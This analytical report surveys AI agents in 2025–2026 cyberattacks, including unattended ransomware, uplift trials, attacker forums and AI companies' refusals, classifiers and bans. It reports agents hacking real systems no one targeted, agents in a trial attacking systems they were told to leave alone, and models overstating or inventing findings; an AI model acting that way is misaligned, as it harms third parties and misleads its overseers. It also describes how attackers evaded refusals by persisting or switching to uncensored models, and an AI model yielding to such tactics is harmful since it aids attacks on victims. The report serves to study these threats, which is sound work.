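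The attack fits the definition of unattended operation used here if the operator gave the agent the password at the start. If he supplied it after the agent had already explored the first server, he intervened during the run, and the attack was supervised at that point. The sources also disagree about who carried out the first break-in. HSToday's article credits it to the agent, while Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), a security company's commentary, says the attacker exploited the first flaw and the model carried out the rest.

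Clark suggests the model might have invented both the email address and the payment address in the ransom note. He found no earlier record of the email address in threat databases or victim forums. If both were invented, the agent would have completed every technical step of an extortion without giving its operator any way to collect a ransom.

An attack that people prepared can still be called "unattended", because the word describes only the run. But the preparation affects how the human work adds up across victims. Suppose it takes 40 hours (an invented number). That is 40 hours of human work for a single victim, but 6 minutes per victim if the same system then attacks 400 by itself. In supervised execution, every new victim takes up more of the operator's time.

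The work after the run is harder to spread out in this way. Each victim who answers a ransom note needs a reply, and somebody has to find a buyer for stolen data. Attackers may hand more of this work to models too. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the same attacker started a second campaign within weeks, using a new program built to destroy AI models. A person presumably decided that the second campaign was worth running, even if an agent wrote the program.

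Happe and colleagues argue that human approval is a safety measure for well-meaning users, who can stop a tool before it causes an accident, but provides no security against a malicious user, who can simply approve everything. Removing the operator from a criminal attack may therefore remove little restraint. The main change is that the attack no longer waits while he reads and decides. He also loses the chance to call off an attack that has gone further than he wanted, which only some criminals would care about.

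### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No criminal or spy had directed it. Otto, who edits the news site CyberScoop, writes that the agent didn't appear to be aiming at specific targets. CyberScoop also reports that California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer.

In a similar case, a model attacked real systems during a security test that Anthropic has discussed. In such tests, a model has to break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* explains that the model's search led it onto the open internet, where it mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It got in through ordinary weaknesses such as weak and reused passwords, and in one case reached a database with several hundred rows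 of real data.

These incidents are strong evidence of capability, because nobody had an interest in guiding the model toward those victims. They went further than JadePuffer in one respect, because no person chose the target. But they provide no evidence about how often criminals and spies let agents run unattended, or how well it works for them. An AI company may be testing a model that is more capable and less restricted than any an attacker can get.

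People still built and started the systems, but they hadn't supplied stolen passwords for those victims or planned to sell what the agents found. A company can prevent such accidents by isolating its tests from the internet, but that wouldn't stop someone like JadePuffer's operator, who wants his agent to reach other people's computers.

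## Where do the models fail, and who makes up for it?

The models attackers use invent results, write exploits that don't work, and act conspicuously enough for defenders to notice. Software can now correct many of these mistakes by trying again when the failure is obvious, such as a rejected password. People still have to catch the less obvious ones, such as a worthless document that a model reports as a major find. Operators also make mistakes, and many leave their attack servers accessible to anyone who finds them.

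### Invented and overstated results

The best-documented case is GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign in which operators approved the main steps. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check its output carefully.

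A false password is easy to catch because it fails as soon as someone tries it. Software can run that test, and the extortionist GTG-50020 had a workflow that retested his agents' findings. When a model wrongly rates a document as valuable, the error is harder to catch because whoever checks has to know what is already public and what the intelligence service wants to learn.

An operator who doesn't check may act on a false report, such as the JadePuffer agent's unsupported claim to have copied the victim's data. An extortionist might believe such a claim and threaten to publish files he doesn't have. An invented result doesn't always hurt the attacker, because the victim might believe the threat and pay.

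A second model could do some of the checking, but there is little evidence of how well this works for attackers. The agents in the malware lab that Sophos found worked together but still reported more success than their test output clearly supported. Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistake.

### The PHP exploits of October 2026

As Otto reported, most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that followed the two PHP patches of October 21 didn't work and were probably generated by AI. Researchers or hobbyists may have published some of them, so they aren't a representative sample of what criminals use.

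Attackers can clearly tell whether an exploit works by running it against a copy of the vulnerable software and seeing if it gives them access. GTG-10007's agents ran such tests in the team's own lab. When people publish exploits without testing them, others have to do it, including defenders, who must find out which of several hundred exploits are dangerous.

Attackers still have working exploits despite these failures. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show how many of these flaws AI found.

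### Thirteen minutes inside an internet provider

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed record of an attack that kept adjusting after failures. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider.

The intruder got in through a custom web application on one of the provider's servers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) explains that the first commands identified the type of machine. The intruder then concentrated on the parts of the application that handled database access instead of exploring the whole server. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the intruder was searching subscriber records that included names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, three more servers had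 webshells.

Several things went wrong along the way, and the intruder changed approach each time:

- **Failed logins.** When the database rejected a login, the intruder tried other accounts and connection details.
- **Faulty software.** A program for reading the results of earlier searches couldn't handle some of the formats it met. The intruder repaired it and used the results in other tasks.
- **Blocked connections.** Some compromised servers couldn't reach the attacker's systems directly. Within minutes, the intruder found another server that could, and passed their traffic through it.

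The intruder was still collecting data while spreading to other servers and setting up the relay. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that only a few hours passed between the first recorded contact with the attacker's console and containment. These times leave out any preparation before the first recorded event, so the operation may have taken much longer.

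Microsoft connected the attack to AI through a server that the compromised machines contacted. The server hosted a console for CyberStrikeAI, a platform that gives agents tools for authorized security testing. According to Decipher, the platform can read a tool's output, change the settings and retry without an operator, which fits what happened at the provider. But Microsoft says the console doesn't show how the intruder performed each action, or how the operator and the AI divided the work.

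Decipher says the operation set up the relay "autonomously," a stronger claim than Microsoft makes, but a skilled person can also reroute traffic in a few minutes. Software probably carried out many of the steps, since the tasks overlapped and one person would struggle to do them all at once. The overlap doesn't show whether a person told the software to look for subscriber records or approved the spread to other servers.

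Many of the failures also weren't caused by the model. A blocked connection, for example, would have stopped a human intruder too. The faulty program would be a better example of AI correcting itself if a model both wrote and repaired it, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

Microsoft found similar habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government organization, a national rail operator and a retailer. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) says the intrusions shared a way of naming tasks, a style of writing commands, and a quick cycle of trying, failing and fixing. Microsoft couldn't link the seven to one operator or campaign, and hasn't confirmed that they involved CyberStrikeAI. If several unrelated attackers were responsible, the persistence probably comes from the type of software they used, not from one unusually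 patient person.

### Agents that explained their own mistakes

The Google-owned cloud security company Wiz found more direct evidence of self-correction in three attacks it analyzed in October 2026. *ИИ ломает, ИИ ошибается, ИИ исправляется* (Antipov, 2026) describes what the attackers left behind.

In one attack, intruders took over a server running Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, and used it to attack dozens of other Flowise servers. They created 99 different scripts in a day, with new ones appearing every minute or two. One script contained an explanation of why the previous version had checked access keys incorrectly and how to fix it.

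Another attack began at a company's internet gateway. In four and a half hours, the intruders took 602 distinct steps along 12 lines of attack, an average of one step every 27 seconds. When requests failed, the tools tried other tactics and routes.

In the remaining case, the intruders broke in through a service belonging to the victim's AI agent. They stole cloud credentials and spread to several parts of the system, producing more than 150 scripts in 21 hours. The files contained 803 lines of explanatory comments. In one comment, the writer compared its results with those of "another agent" and discussed why their attempts to reach a database had gone differently. Of these cases, this one comes closest to one model checking another's work, although the writer was comparing results rather than reviewing them.

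The incorrect key check resembles GTG-1002's false credentials, since both are errors about whether a stolen key or password works. In 2025 the operators had to find such errors, while in the Flowise attack the next script corrected one. That is a good sign for attackers, but written explanations exist only for mistakes that were noticed. If a model wrongly classified a server as worthless and moved on, there would be no correction to find. Wiz also warns that the three attacks involved different degrees of autonomy, and that some of its conclusions depend on indirect evidence.

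### Noise

An agent that keeps trying creates a lot of activity for defenders to notice. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a later report from Wiz, describes agents that guess passwords in bulk, create test accounts and try every part of a website they can reach. The agents also give accounts and files names that mark them as part of a security test. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise reports that agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces.

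McCarthy and Ramati tracked one campaign, which they call ARTEX-Harvester, to more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November 2026. Against a single target, the attacker sent requests through more than 220 internet addresses, and almost every request came from a different one, so blocking individual addresses was nearly useless. Changing addresses did not hide the labels or the strange behavior, and Wiz's products flagged the activity using rules that don't depend on recognizing AI.

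The attacks set off alarms but still caused serious damage. At one organization, the attacker used stolen credentials to reach private code and copy the passwords and keys that the company's systems used. He also gained full control of a cluster of machines. Wiz sells the products that raised these alarms, so its claim that such attacks are "far from stealthy" may not apply to companies with weaker monitoring.

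Nobody seems to correct most of this noise. An operator could slow the agents down or limit what they try, but would lose some of the speed that makes them useful. Making up for other failures also adds to the noise, because an agent that needs 50 attempts leaves more traces than a person who needs two.

### Attackers who leave their own doors open

The campaign is named after ARTEX, an open-source agent system for security testing. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and many unrelated attackers have since adopted it. McCarthy and Ramati explain that its web console was reachable from the internet by default, often still set to its original password, and that many operators never secured it.

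This carelessness has helped investigators. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, explains that the security company CrowdStrike identified ARTEX as the tool used from settings files and session histories it recovered from the operators' own servers. Researchers also found exploit_agent on an exposed server.

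Exposed ARTEX consoles have kept appearing despite publicity. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 of them, about 90% of which first appeared after the tool was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. This figure doesn't measure the number of attackers, because the researchers counted internet addresses, one operator may use several, and some consoles may belong to legitimate testers.

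These exposures come from the software's design and the operator's neglect, so a more capable model won't necessarily prevent them. They may become more common if agents let people carry out attacks without learning how to run a server safely.

### Which failures have shrunk since 2025?

| Failure | What corrects it | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False credentials | Trying them | Probably less of a problem |
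| Faulty code and failed requests | Repeated attempts | Much less of a problem in the best cases |
| Exploits that don't work | Testing them on a copy of the software | Unclear |
| Worthless finds that a model calls valuable | A person reading them | No clear improvement |
| Noise | Usually nothing | No clear improvement, and possibly worse |
| Exposed attack servers | The operator, if he notices | More cases |

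In 2025, AI mostly supported and sped up what attackers already did, according to Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026*. The clearest improvement has been in recovering from errors. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described leading models as poor at this, but by autumn attackers' tools were correcting mistakes and changing tactics for hours in real networks.

This comparison is based on individual cases. Nobody has published the share of agents' attempts that failed each year, and companies have more reason to write about an agent that recovered than one that got stuck. It's also hard to tell how much of the progress came from better models and how much from better scaffolding. Vehent says the ARTEX campaigns used mid-tier open-weight models and needed no zero-days, so much of the progress may have come from scaffolding that returns every error to the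 model and prompts it to try again.

Models' false claims about the value of what they find seem likely to persist longer than false claims about passwords, because a wrong password produces an error and there is no similar signal that a stolen file is unimportant. Better models may judge files more accurately, but they would still need information about what the operator wants.

### Does unreliability keep people necessary?

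In November 2025, Anthropic thought that poor reliability limited attackers' use of agents, and VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports that Microsoft said the same. On this view, an operator has to supervise the model closely because he can't trust its output. BOSSAI's operator didn't, and he missed targets that he might have valued.

Reliability may matter less when another attempt costs almost nothing. A cheap model that fails 19 times out of 20 may still be good enough if nobody has to supervise it. Decipher quotes a November alert in which the FBI reported that the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it analyzed mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because of their "relatively low cost."

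Which view is right depends largely on how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt has a 5% chance of getting in and a 1% chance of making the defenders shut him out, and that otherwise he can try again. His chance of getting in before they shut him out is 5 / (5 + 1), or about 83%. If a better model doubles his chance per attempt to 10%, his overall chance rises only to about 91%.

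Against more alert defenders, who shut him out after 20% of attempts, the same improvement raises his chance of success from 20% to about 33%. Reliability therefore matters most where defenders respond quickly. The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. But a model that has misunderstood the system may repeat the same mistake 50 times, and might need a person to point it out.

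A criminal who will take any victim can tolerate even the worse odds. At 20%, he would still get into about 200 of 1,000 such companies and could ignore the rest, much as one attacker who targeted FortiGate firewalls abandoned hardened networks for easier ones. A spy who wants to get into one particular ministry can't switch to another target if the defenders notice him, so he has good reason to keep a person checking the model's work, even if every retry is free.

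Being able to retry easily also helps attackers more with breaking into a network than with judging what they find there. An agent can try a thousand passwords and detect which one works. But if it sends its operator a thousand files and labels them all important, the operator still has to read them or trust another model to do it.

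## Do models make unskilled attackers capable, or skilled attackers faster?

Models do both, but there is much stronger evidence that they let one person attack more victims in less time. For most of 2025, there was little sign that they turned beginners into capable attackers. By spring 2026, agents could complete practice attacks that almost everyone using a chatbot had failed to complete. Nobody has yet shown that a beginner with an agent can reliably get past alert defenders.

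### How to measure uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than he could have achieved without it, using existing hacking software, hired help or a different model. Suppose a beginner uses a model to attack 100 companies and gets into 12. The uplift is two companies if he would have got into 10 with a script bought on a criminal forum, and 12 if he would have got into none.

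A successful attack that used AI is therefore not enough to show uplift. Investigators know that the attacker reached 12 companies that month, but they can't tell how many the attacker would have reached without the model.

Heavy reliance on a model doesn't prove that an attacker is unskilled. Anthropic (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still had Claude do much of the programming. His logs might look much like those of someone who couldn't program.

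The right baseline for measuring uplift depends on the question. In its September 2026 account, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it, which suits someone asking how AI has affected cybercrime. A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about how much more harm attackers could cause with it than with the models they already have. For example, BOSSAI's operator switched to open-weight models when commercial ones refused to help with his attacks. A more compliant commercial model would have helped him only to the extent that it was better than the open-weight ones.

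A model gives an attacker skill if he can do something he couldn't before, speed if the same task takes him less time, and scale if he can attack more victims. These gains are easy to confuse because each can lead to more victims. Suppose an attacker breaks into 1% of the companies he tries. If he tries 100 a month, he has one victim. If a model lets him try 5,000, he has 50, although his success rate is still 1% and would rise only if he became more skilled.

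### The FortiGate campaign

The best-known example of an unskilled attacker using AI is a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, devices that control the traffic between a company's network and the internet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. Some of the devices belonged to the same organization. Amazon thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, probably after money.

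He used at least two commercial AI services throughout. He used one to write his tools and plan his attacks, and turned to another when he got stuck inside a network. In one case he gave a model a victim's full network layout, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the systems he couldn't get into. His server held so many custom programs that investigators would normally have suspected a well-funded development team.

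The attacker took the firewalls' settings files, which contained passwords and descriptions of the networks behind them, and used these to get further into those networks. At several organizations he copied the complete database of employees' login credentials. He also targeted backup servers, which often means that an attacker is preparing to deploy ransomware.

AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. He could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, but he couldn't adapt an exploit or work out why an attack had failed. The models gave him technically accurate plans, but he struggled whenever a network differed from what the plan assumed. His notes record repeated failures against patched or closed-off systems. He concluded that one victim's most important systems were "well-protected," and he generally moved on when he met such defenses.

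The initial break-ins required little skill. The attacker got in through firewall login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. Software for guessing passwords in bulk is much older than AI models, so a patient beginner could probably have broken into many of the same devices without AI.

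The model probably helped more after the break-in. The attacker needed programs to turn hundreds of stolen settings files into usable lists of passwords and networks, and he apparently couldn't have written those programs himself. Amazon estimates that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and a team that bought ready-made tools might have been smaller.

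The campaign is thus strong evidence that AI let the attacker operate at a larger scale, and some evidence that it made the attacker more skilled. Amazon similarly wrote that the attacker's advantage was in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill."

### A lone hacktivist

The French-speaking political hacker described earlier, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, got much further into his targets. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, which included details of party donors and members, student applications and about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. He also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

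He then built a search engine to expose supporters of the political movement he opposed, letting anyone look them up by name. It combined the data he had stolen with tens of millions of rows from other breaches, including national health identifiers. Anthropic says one person created the entire platform, and calls it one of the clearest cases of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy.

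It is much less clear that he was unskilled. Anthropic presents him as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers, but doesn't describe his training or what he could do before he used Claude. He managed a group of agents, had different models check each other's findings, and exploited a flaw that nobody had documented. Either a beginner following Claude's suggestions or an experienced programmer trying to save time might have done all this. GTG-10007's student operators may not have been unskilled either, since they were studying computing.

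In this case, one person programmed a large search engine, broke into more than a dozen organizations and sorted the stolen data, work that would once have taken several people. Whatever his skill was, this is a gain in speed and scale.

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers," and that intent now distinguishes states from other attackers more than sophistication does. In the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28). But Anthropic says it chose the September cases because they were especially notable, so they can't show how most unskilled users fare. It also says that "the attacks themselves are familiar," relying on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and that AI has mainly changed what such attacks cost.

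### The man who sold ransomware he couldn't write

A British-based criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004 offers better evidence of a gain in skill. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that he had "only basic coding skills," yet he had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January of that year. He asked $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from antivirus software.

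According to Anthropic, the developer seemed unable to write or fix the malware's encryption or detection-avoidance code without Claude. The malware was still capable, and it improved as he kept asking for changes. If Anthropic judged his ability correctly, the model let him make something he couldn't have made himself.

He could have offered criminals someone else's ransomware instead, so the uplift to his business may have been smaller. The uplift to his customers is less clear, because gangs already leased ransomware to affiliates who couldn't write their own. Anthropic, which banned his account, names no victims of his programs in its description of the case.

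The same report includes a larger example, though it involves fraud rather than hacking. North Korea places workers in remote programming jobs at Western companies to earn money for its weapons programs, and it used to train them for years at elite universities. Anthropic found workers who apparently couldn't do basic programming or write a professional email without Claude, yet held jobs at large companies and satisfied their employers. This finding also depends on Anthropic's interpretation of what the workers asked Claude. It suggests that models can replace skill most easily in ordinary programming, where they have had the most training and an employer will point out mistakes.

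### What criminals tell each other

If models were turning beginners into capable attackers, beginners would probably talk about it. Hughes and colleagues looked for such talk in 97,895 forum threads about AI that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely.

They found that beginners got little use from AI programming tools and mostly preferred the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. People who could program reported saving time. Several forum members argued that a user has to understand code to notice when the model has broken something and to ask for the right repair. When one member posted a method for using a model to disguise malware, another replied that it would make a threat analyst's job very easy.

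Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to products sold as AI for criminals, but no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT."

A lack of discussion on forums is weak evidence, because someone with a profitable method may keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues respond that forum users have usually produced guides and paid services for anything that works, yet the researchers found almost none for using AI in break-ins. They accept that some criminals may have moved to private channels. Their sample also ends in December 2025, a month before the FortiGate campaign began.

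Security companies have drawn different conclusions from similar forum discussions. Sophos found only a handful of forum users adopting AI, mainly for spam and for researching targets, while many others stayed skeptical. Group-IB calls AI "core infrastructure" for criminals and says sellers now package it for less skilled buyers. It counted 298,231 replies in forum discussions of AI abuse in 2025. But replies measure interest rather than use, and the count was higher in 2023, at over 300,000. An advertisement for a simple AI hacking tool also doesn't show that its buyers broke into any systems.

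### RAND's trial with chatbots

A controlled trial can compare how similar people do on the same task with and without a model, which real attacks don't allow. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research organization RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, and half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

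The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a whole attack. The tasks involved working through networks, taking control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These results suggest that models help novices more, but most of the differences, including those in speed, were not statistically significant.

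Chance can easily produce an 18-point difference between small groups. Suppose 40 novices have AI and 40 don't, and about half of each group would finish anyway (these numbers are invented). Even if AI made no difference, the gap between the groups would fall anywhere between 0 and 22 points in 19 out of 20 such trials. So the trial doesn't establish whether models helped novices.

Another problem with the speed figures is that they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true gain would be larger than 2.2 times.

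Novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model may have taught beginners some basics or encouraged them to keep going. This differs from carrying out the attack. The models refused some requests from half of the participants with access, so the trial measured what people achieved with safeguards in place.

The chatbots may have helped so little with whole attacks partly because errors compound across steps. UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly newer model than those in the trial, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, within a fixed computing budget. If an attack needs five such steps in a row and allows no retries, the chance of completing it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps, it falls to 11%. A person who can repair a failed step can do much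 better, but a novice may not know how.

### The same tasks with an agent

In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had eight hours and mostly failed at the harder challenges, but those results soon looked outdated. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved all of them, each in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

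The later test used newer models and ran them as an agent, whereas in the earlier test a person with a chatbot had to carry out each step. The comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

No novices took part in the follow-up. The researchers who ran the agent knew the challenges well, though they kept that knowledge out of their instructions. They infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same result. This is reasonable for these tasks because the operator had so little to do, but it would be less so for an attack in which the operator had to choose between possible victims or decide whether a result was real.

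In one run, the agent also used progress that a different model had left on the same system. This saved time and money, so the figures may slightly overstate the agent's performance. The run also suggests that an attacker's agent could benefit from an earlier intruder's work if the victim hasn't fully cleaned up.

### Forty testers and one network

A more realistic experiment followed in November 2026. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 people into 20 pairs by their experience of penetration testing, which is breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours, the same practice network and the same standard security tools, so the result is close to a measure of uplift over existing software.

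Experts gave each proven weakness between 1 and 8 points. The people with AI did much better on average, and in 18 of the 20 pairs the person with AI scored higher and had more findings. If the model had made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 experiments.

| | Without AI | With AI | The agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
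| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Highest individual score | 158 | 135 | |

The agent working alone scored more points than the average person who used it, but most of the people directing it got past the outermost part of the network, which it never did alone. Together, the users gave it 1,131 instructions or corrections, almost half of them about what to do next. Users who intervened more often tended to score higher, though this may be because better testers had more to tell it.

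Those who reached the internal network found weaknesses on about eight systems each, whether or not they had AI. The model therefore seems to have helped most with getting in. This looks like a gain in skill, but it could be a gain in speed, since some of the people without AI might have got in if given several days.

The person with the highest score worked without AI. One person's result is weak evidence, but it shows that a very good tester can still beat 20 people who have a model. The people without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them serious.

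The main comparison was between pairs with similar experience, so it shows what the model adds for comparable people but not whether beginners or experts gain more. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a study by the training company Hack The Box that addresses that question more directly. The study compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

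This is the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. But Hack The Box didn't assign the agents at random, so the weaker teams that chose them may have been the ones that expected to struggle. Less skilled teams may also have followed an agent's bad suggestions for longer.

Smaller studies give some evidence that models help beginners. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), an engineer with no hacking experience solved four out of five challenges with an agent. Most of the experienced competitors in a small comparison group also failed the fifth. This result comes from one person, who was also one of the researchers. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts became significantly better at recognizing intrusions when they worked with a model, but recognizing an attack is a different skill from carrying one out.

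### From practice networks to real victims

These experiments probably overstate what a beginner could do against a well-run company. RAND's practice systems had no defenders to notice the attack and shut the intruder out, whereas a real security team can do both and may also use AI. Sperisen and colleagues therefore argue that future tests need active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

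The noise that agents make would also help defenders who are paying attention. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked systems they had been told to leave alone, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with AI took 505 such actions in total, and the group without it took 8. Criminals aren't bound by such instructions, but they have reasons to avoid pointless attacks on systems that might be monitored.

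In other ways the experiments may understate the danger. A criminal can work for weeks instead of eight hours, and he may want to succeed more than a paid volunteer. He can also choose his victims. An experiment gives everyone the same target, so a participant who can't get in fails, while the FortiGate attacker moved on to the next company. None of these experiments could measure the gain in scale that made his campaign successful.

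The model Yu and colleagues used is a realistic choice, since the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly ran DeepSeek's Flash models.

### Which gains does the evidence support?

| Evidence | Skill | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate campaign (AWS) | Some, mostly in making tools | Likely, but not measured | Strong |
| GTG-50029 (Anthropic) | Unclear | Strong | Strong for one person |
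| Ransomware seller (Anthropic) | Fairly strong for making malware | Not measured | None shown |
| Forums to the end of 2025 (Hughes and colleagues) | Little for beginners | Modest for people who can program | Mostly in spam and fraud |
| Trial with chatbots (Aguirre and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Not tested |
| Agent on the same tasks (Sperisen and colleagues) | Strong, without defenders | Strong | Not tested |
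| Penetration testers (Yu and colleagues) | Likely | Strong | Not tested |

Asking whether the agent can finish the task by itself may resolve some of the disagreement about who gains more. When it can, as with RAND's challenges, the operator's skill hardly matters. The agent makes a novice capable of solving a challenge he had almost no chance of solving with a chatbot, and it makes an expert faster, saving most of the day he would have needed to solve the same challenge by hand.

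When the agent can't finish alone, an expert should gain more than a novice, because the expert can see why it is stuck and what to try instead. This fits both the network that the agent couldn't enter without human direction and the FortiGate attacker, who had accurate plans from his models but couldn't change them when they failed. In a survey that Yu and colleagues ran alongside their experiment, 87% of the testers who used AI said it still needed at least some human intervention.

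A beginner may therefore do well against companies with weak passwords and old software but still do badly against the companies an expert would want to attack. Many companies are poorly protected in this way, so even this limited improvement could produce a lot of victims.

A lack of technical skill may also have been less of an obstacle than people assume. Hughes and colleagues argue that most cybercrime already relies on ready-made tools, and that success depends more on organizing the work, finding customers and getting paid. If so, even a model that wrote perfect malware would solve a problem that many criminals already solve by buying malware. The ransomware seller could make his product with Claude, but he still had to persuade other criminals to trust him enough to buy it.

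## How far can AI companies stop this use?

AI companies can refuse requests, catch some attackers and close their accounts, but they control only their own services. An attacker who loses access can use someone else's account or run an open-weight model. The most encouraging evidence is that Anthropic found nobody using its strongest models for cyberattacks in the period to August 2026, although one of those models had been public for only about 12 weeks.

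### Two people with the same request

Suppose an employee of a testing firm hired by Norland Freight and a member of the gang each ask a model to check whether a flaw in Norland's website software really lets an intruder in. Their requests can be identical, and so can the exploit the model writes. Only the tester has Norland's permission, which is given in a contract the AI company never sees.

Real cases can be just as hard to tell apart. In 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, studied logs that AI tools had left on the computers of people it suspected of malicious activity. One set covered 64 sessions by a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who tested shopping and healthcare websites. He had a security company's report and worked partly in a test environment, which suggested he was a legitimate consultant. But he also asked the model to find real passwords,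 and the tool it built tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. Talos had his whole working history and still couldn't settle whether he was authorized, and a model that sees one request at a time has much less information.

The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose a company receives a million security-related requests in a week, of which 1,000 come from attackers (these numbers are invented). Its detector catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The detector therefore flags 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so if the company blocks everything flagged, it blocks about ten legitimate requests for each malicious one.

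### What refusals achieve

The first measure is training, in which developers reward a model for declining harmful requests and helping with acceptable ones so that it learns to tell them apart.

Cisco Talos concluded that, across models and platforms, these refusals "did not provide much protection." Most of the people it observed got models to comply without sophisticated techniques.

Some refusals came too late. A man with little understanding of programming, who apparently controlled almost 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected more strongly as his purpose became clear, but it had already written the basic tool.

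In another case, a model refused in time, but the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. He was a Spanish speaker looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. His agent later copied a database of more than 1,300 users from one of the apps.

Refusals caused trouble for some users. The man with the Android TVs had to argue with the model every time he wanted something repaired. In other logs, models often refused to test a company's systems without proof of authorization, and one would look for flaws but not change anything on a live system. Refusals may therefore be most effective against people who depend on the model for everything, because they can't repair or finish the work themselves.

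The Talos study is much better evidence that refusals fail against people who persist than it is of how often refusals work. Talos could study only people who left logs behind, and someone who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to find.

### Detection, bans and shared intelligence

Companies also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A classifier can block a request or send it to a weaker model. Investigators can then review an account's activity over days or weeks, where misuse is easier to recognize than in a single request. For example, someone who asks the same question about 600 firewalls in 55 countries is less likely to have an innocent reason than someone who asks about one.

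When investigators are confident enough of misuse, they ban the account. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September 2026 report, but many of the attackers had already stolen data from several victims. A banned attacker can also look for another account.

Sharing information about attackers can help where a ban doesn't. Anthropic passed information about the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates to governments, other companies and the victims. A victim who learns of a stolen password can change it, and another AI company can look for the same person among its own users. There is little public evidence of how often such warnings stop an attack in progress.

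### Why did nobody misuse Fable or Mythos?

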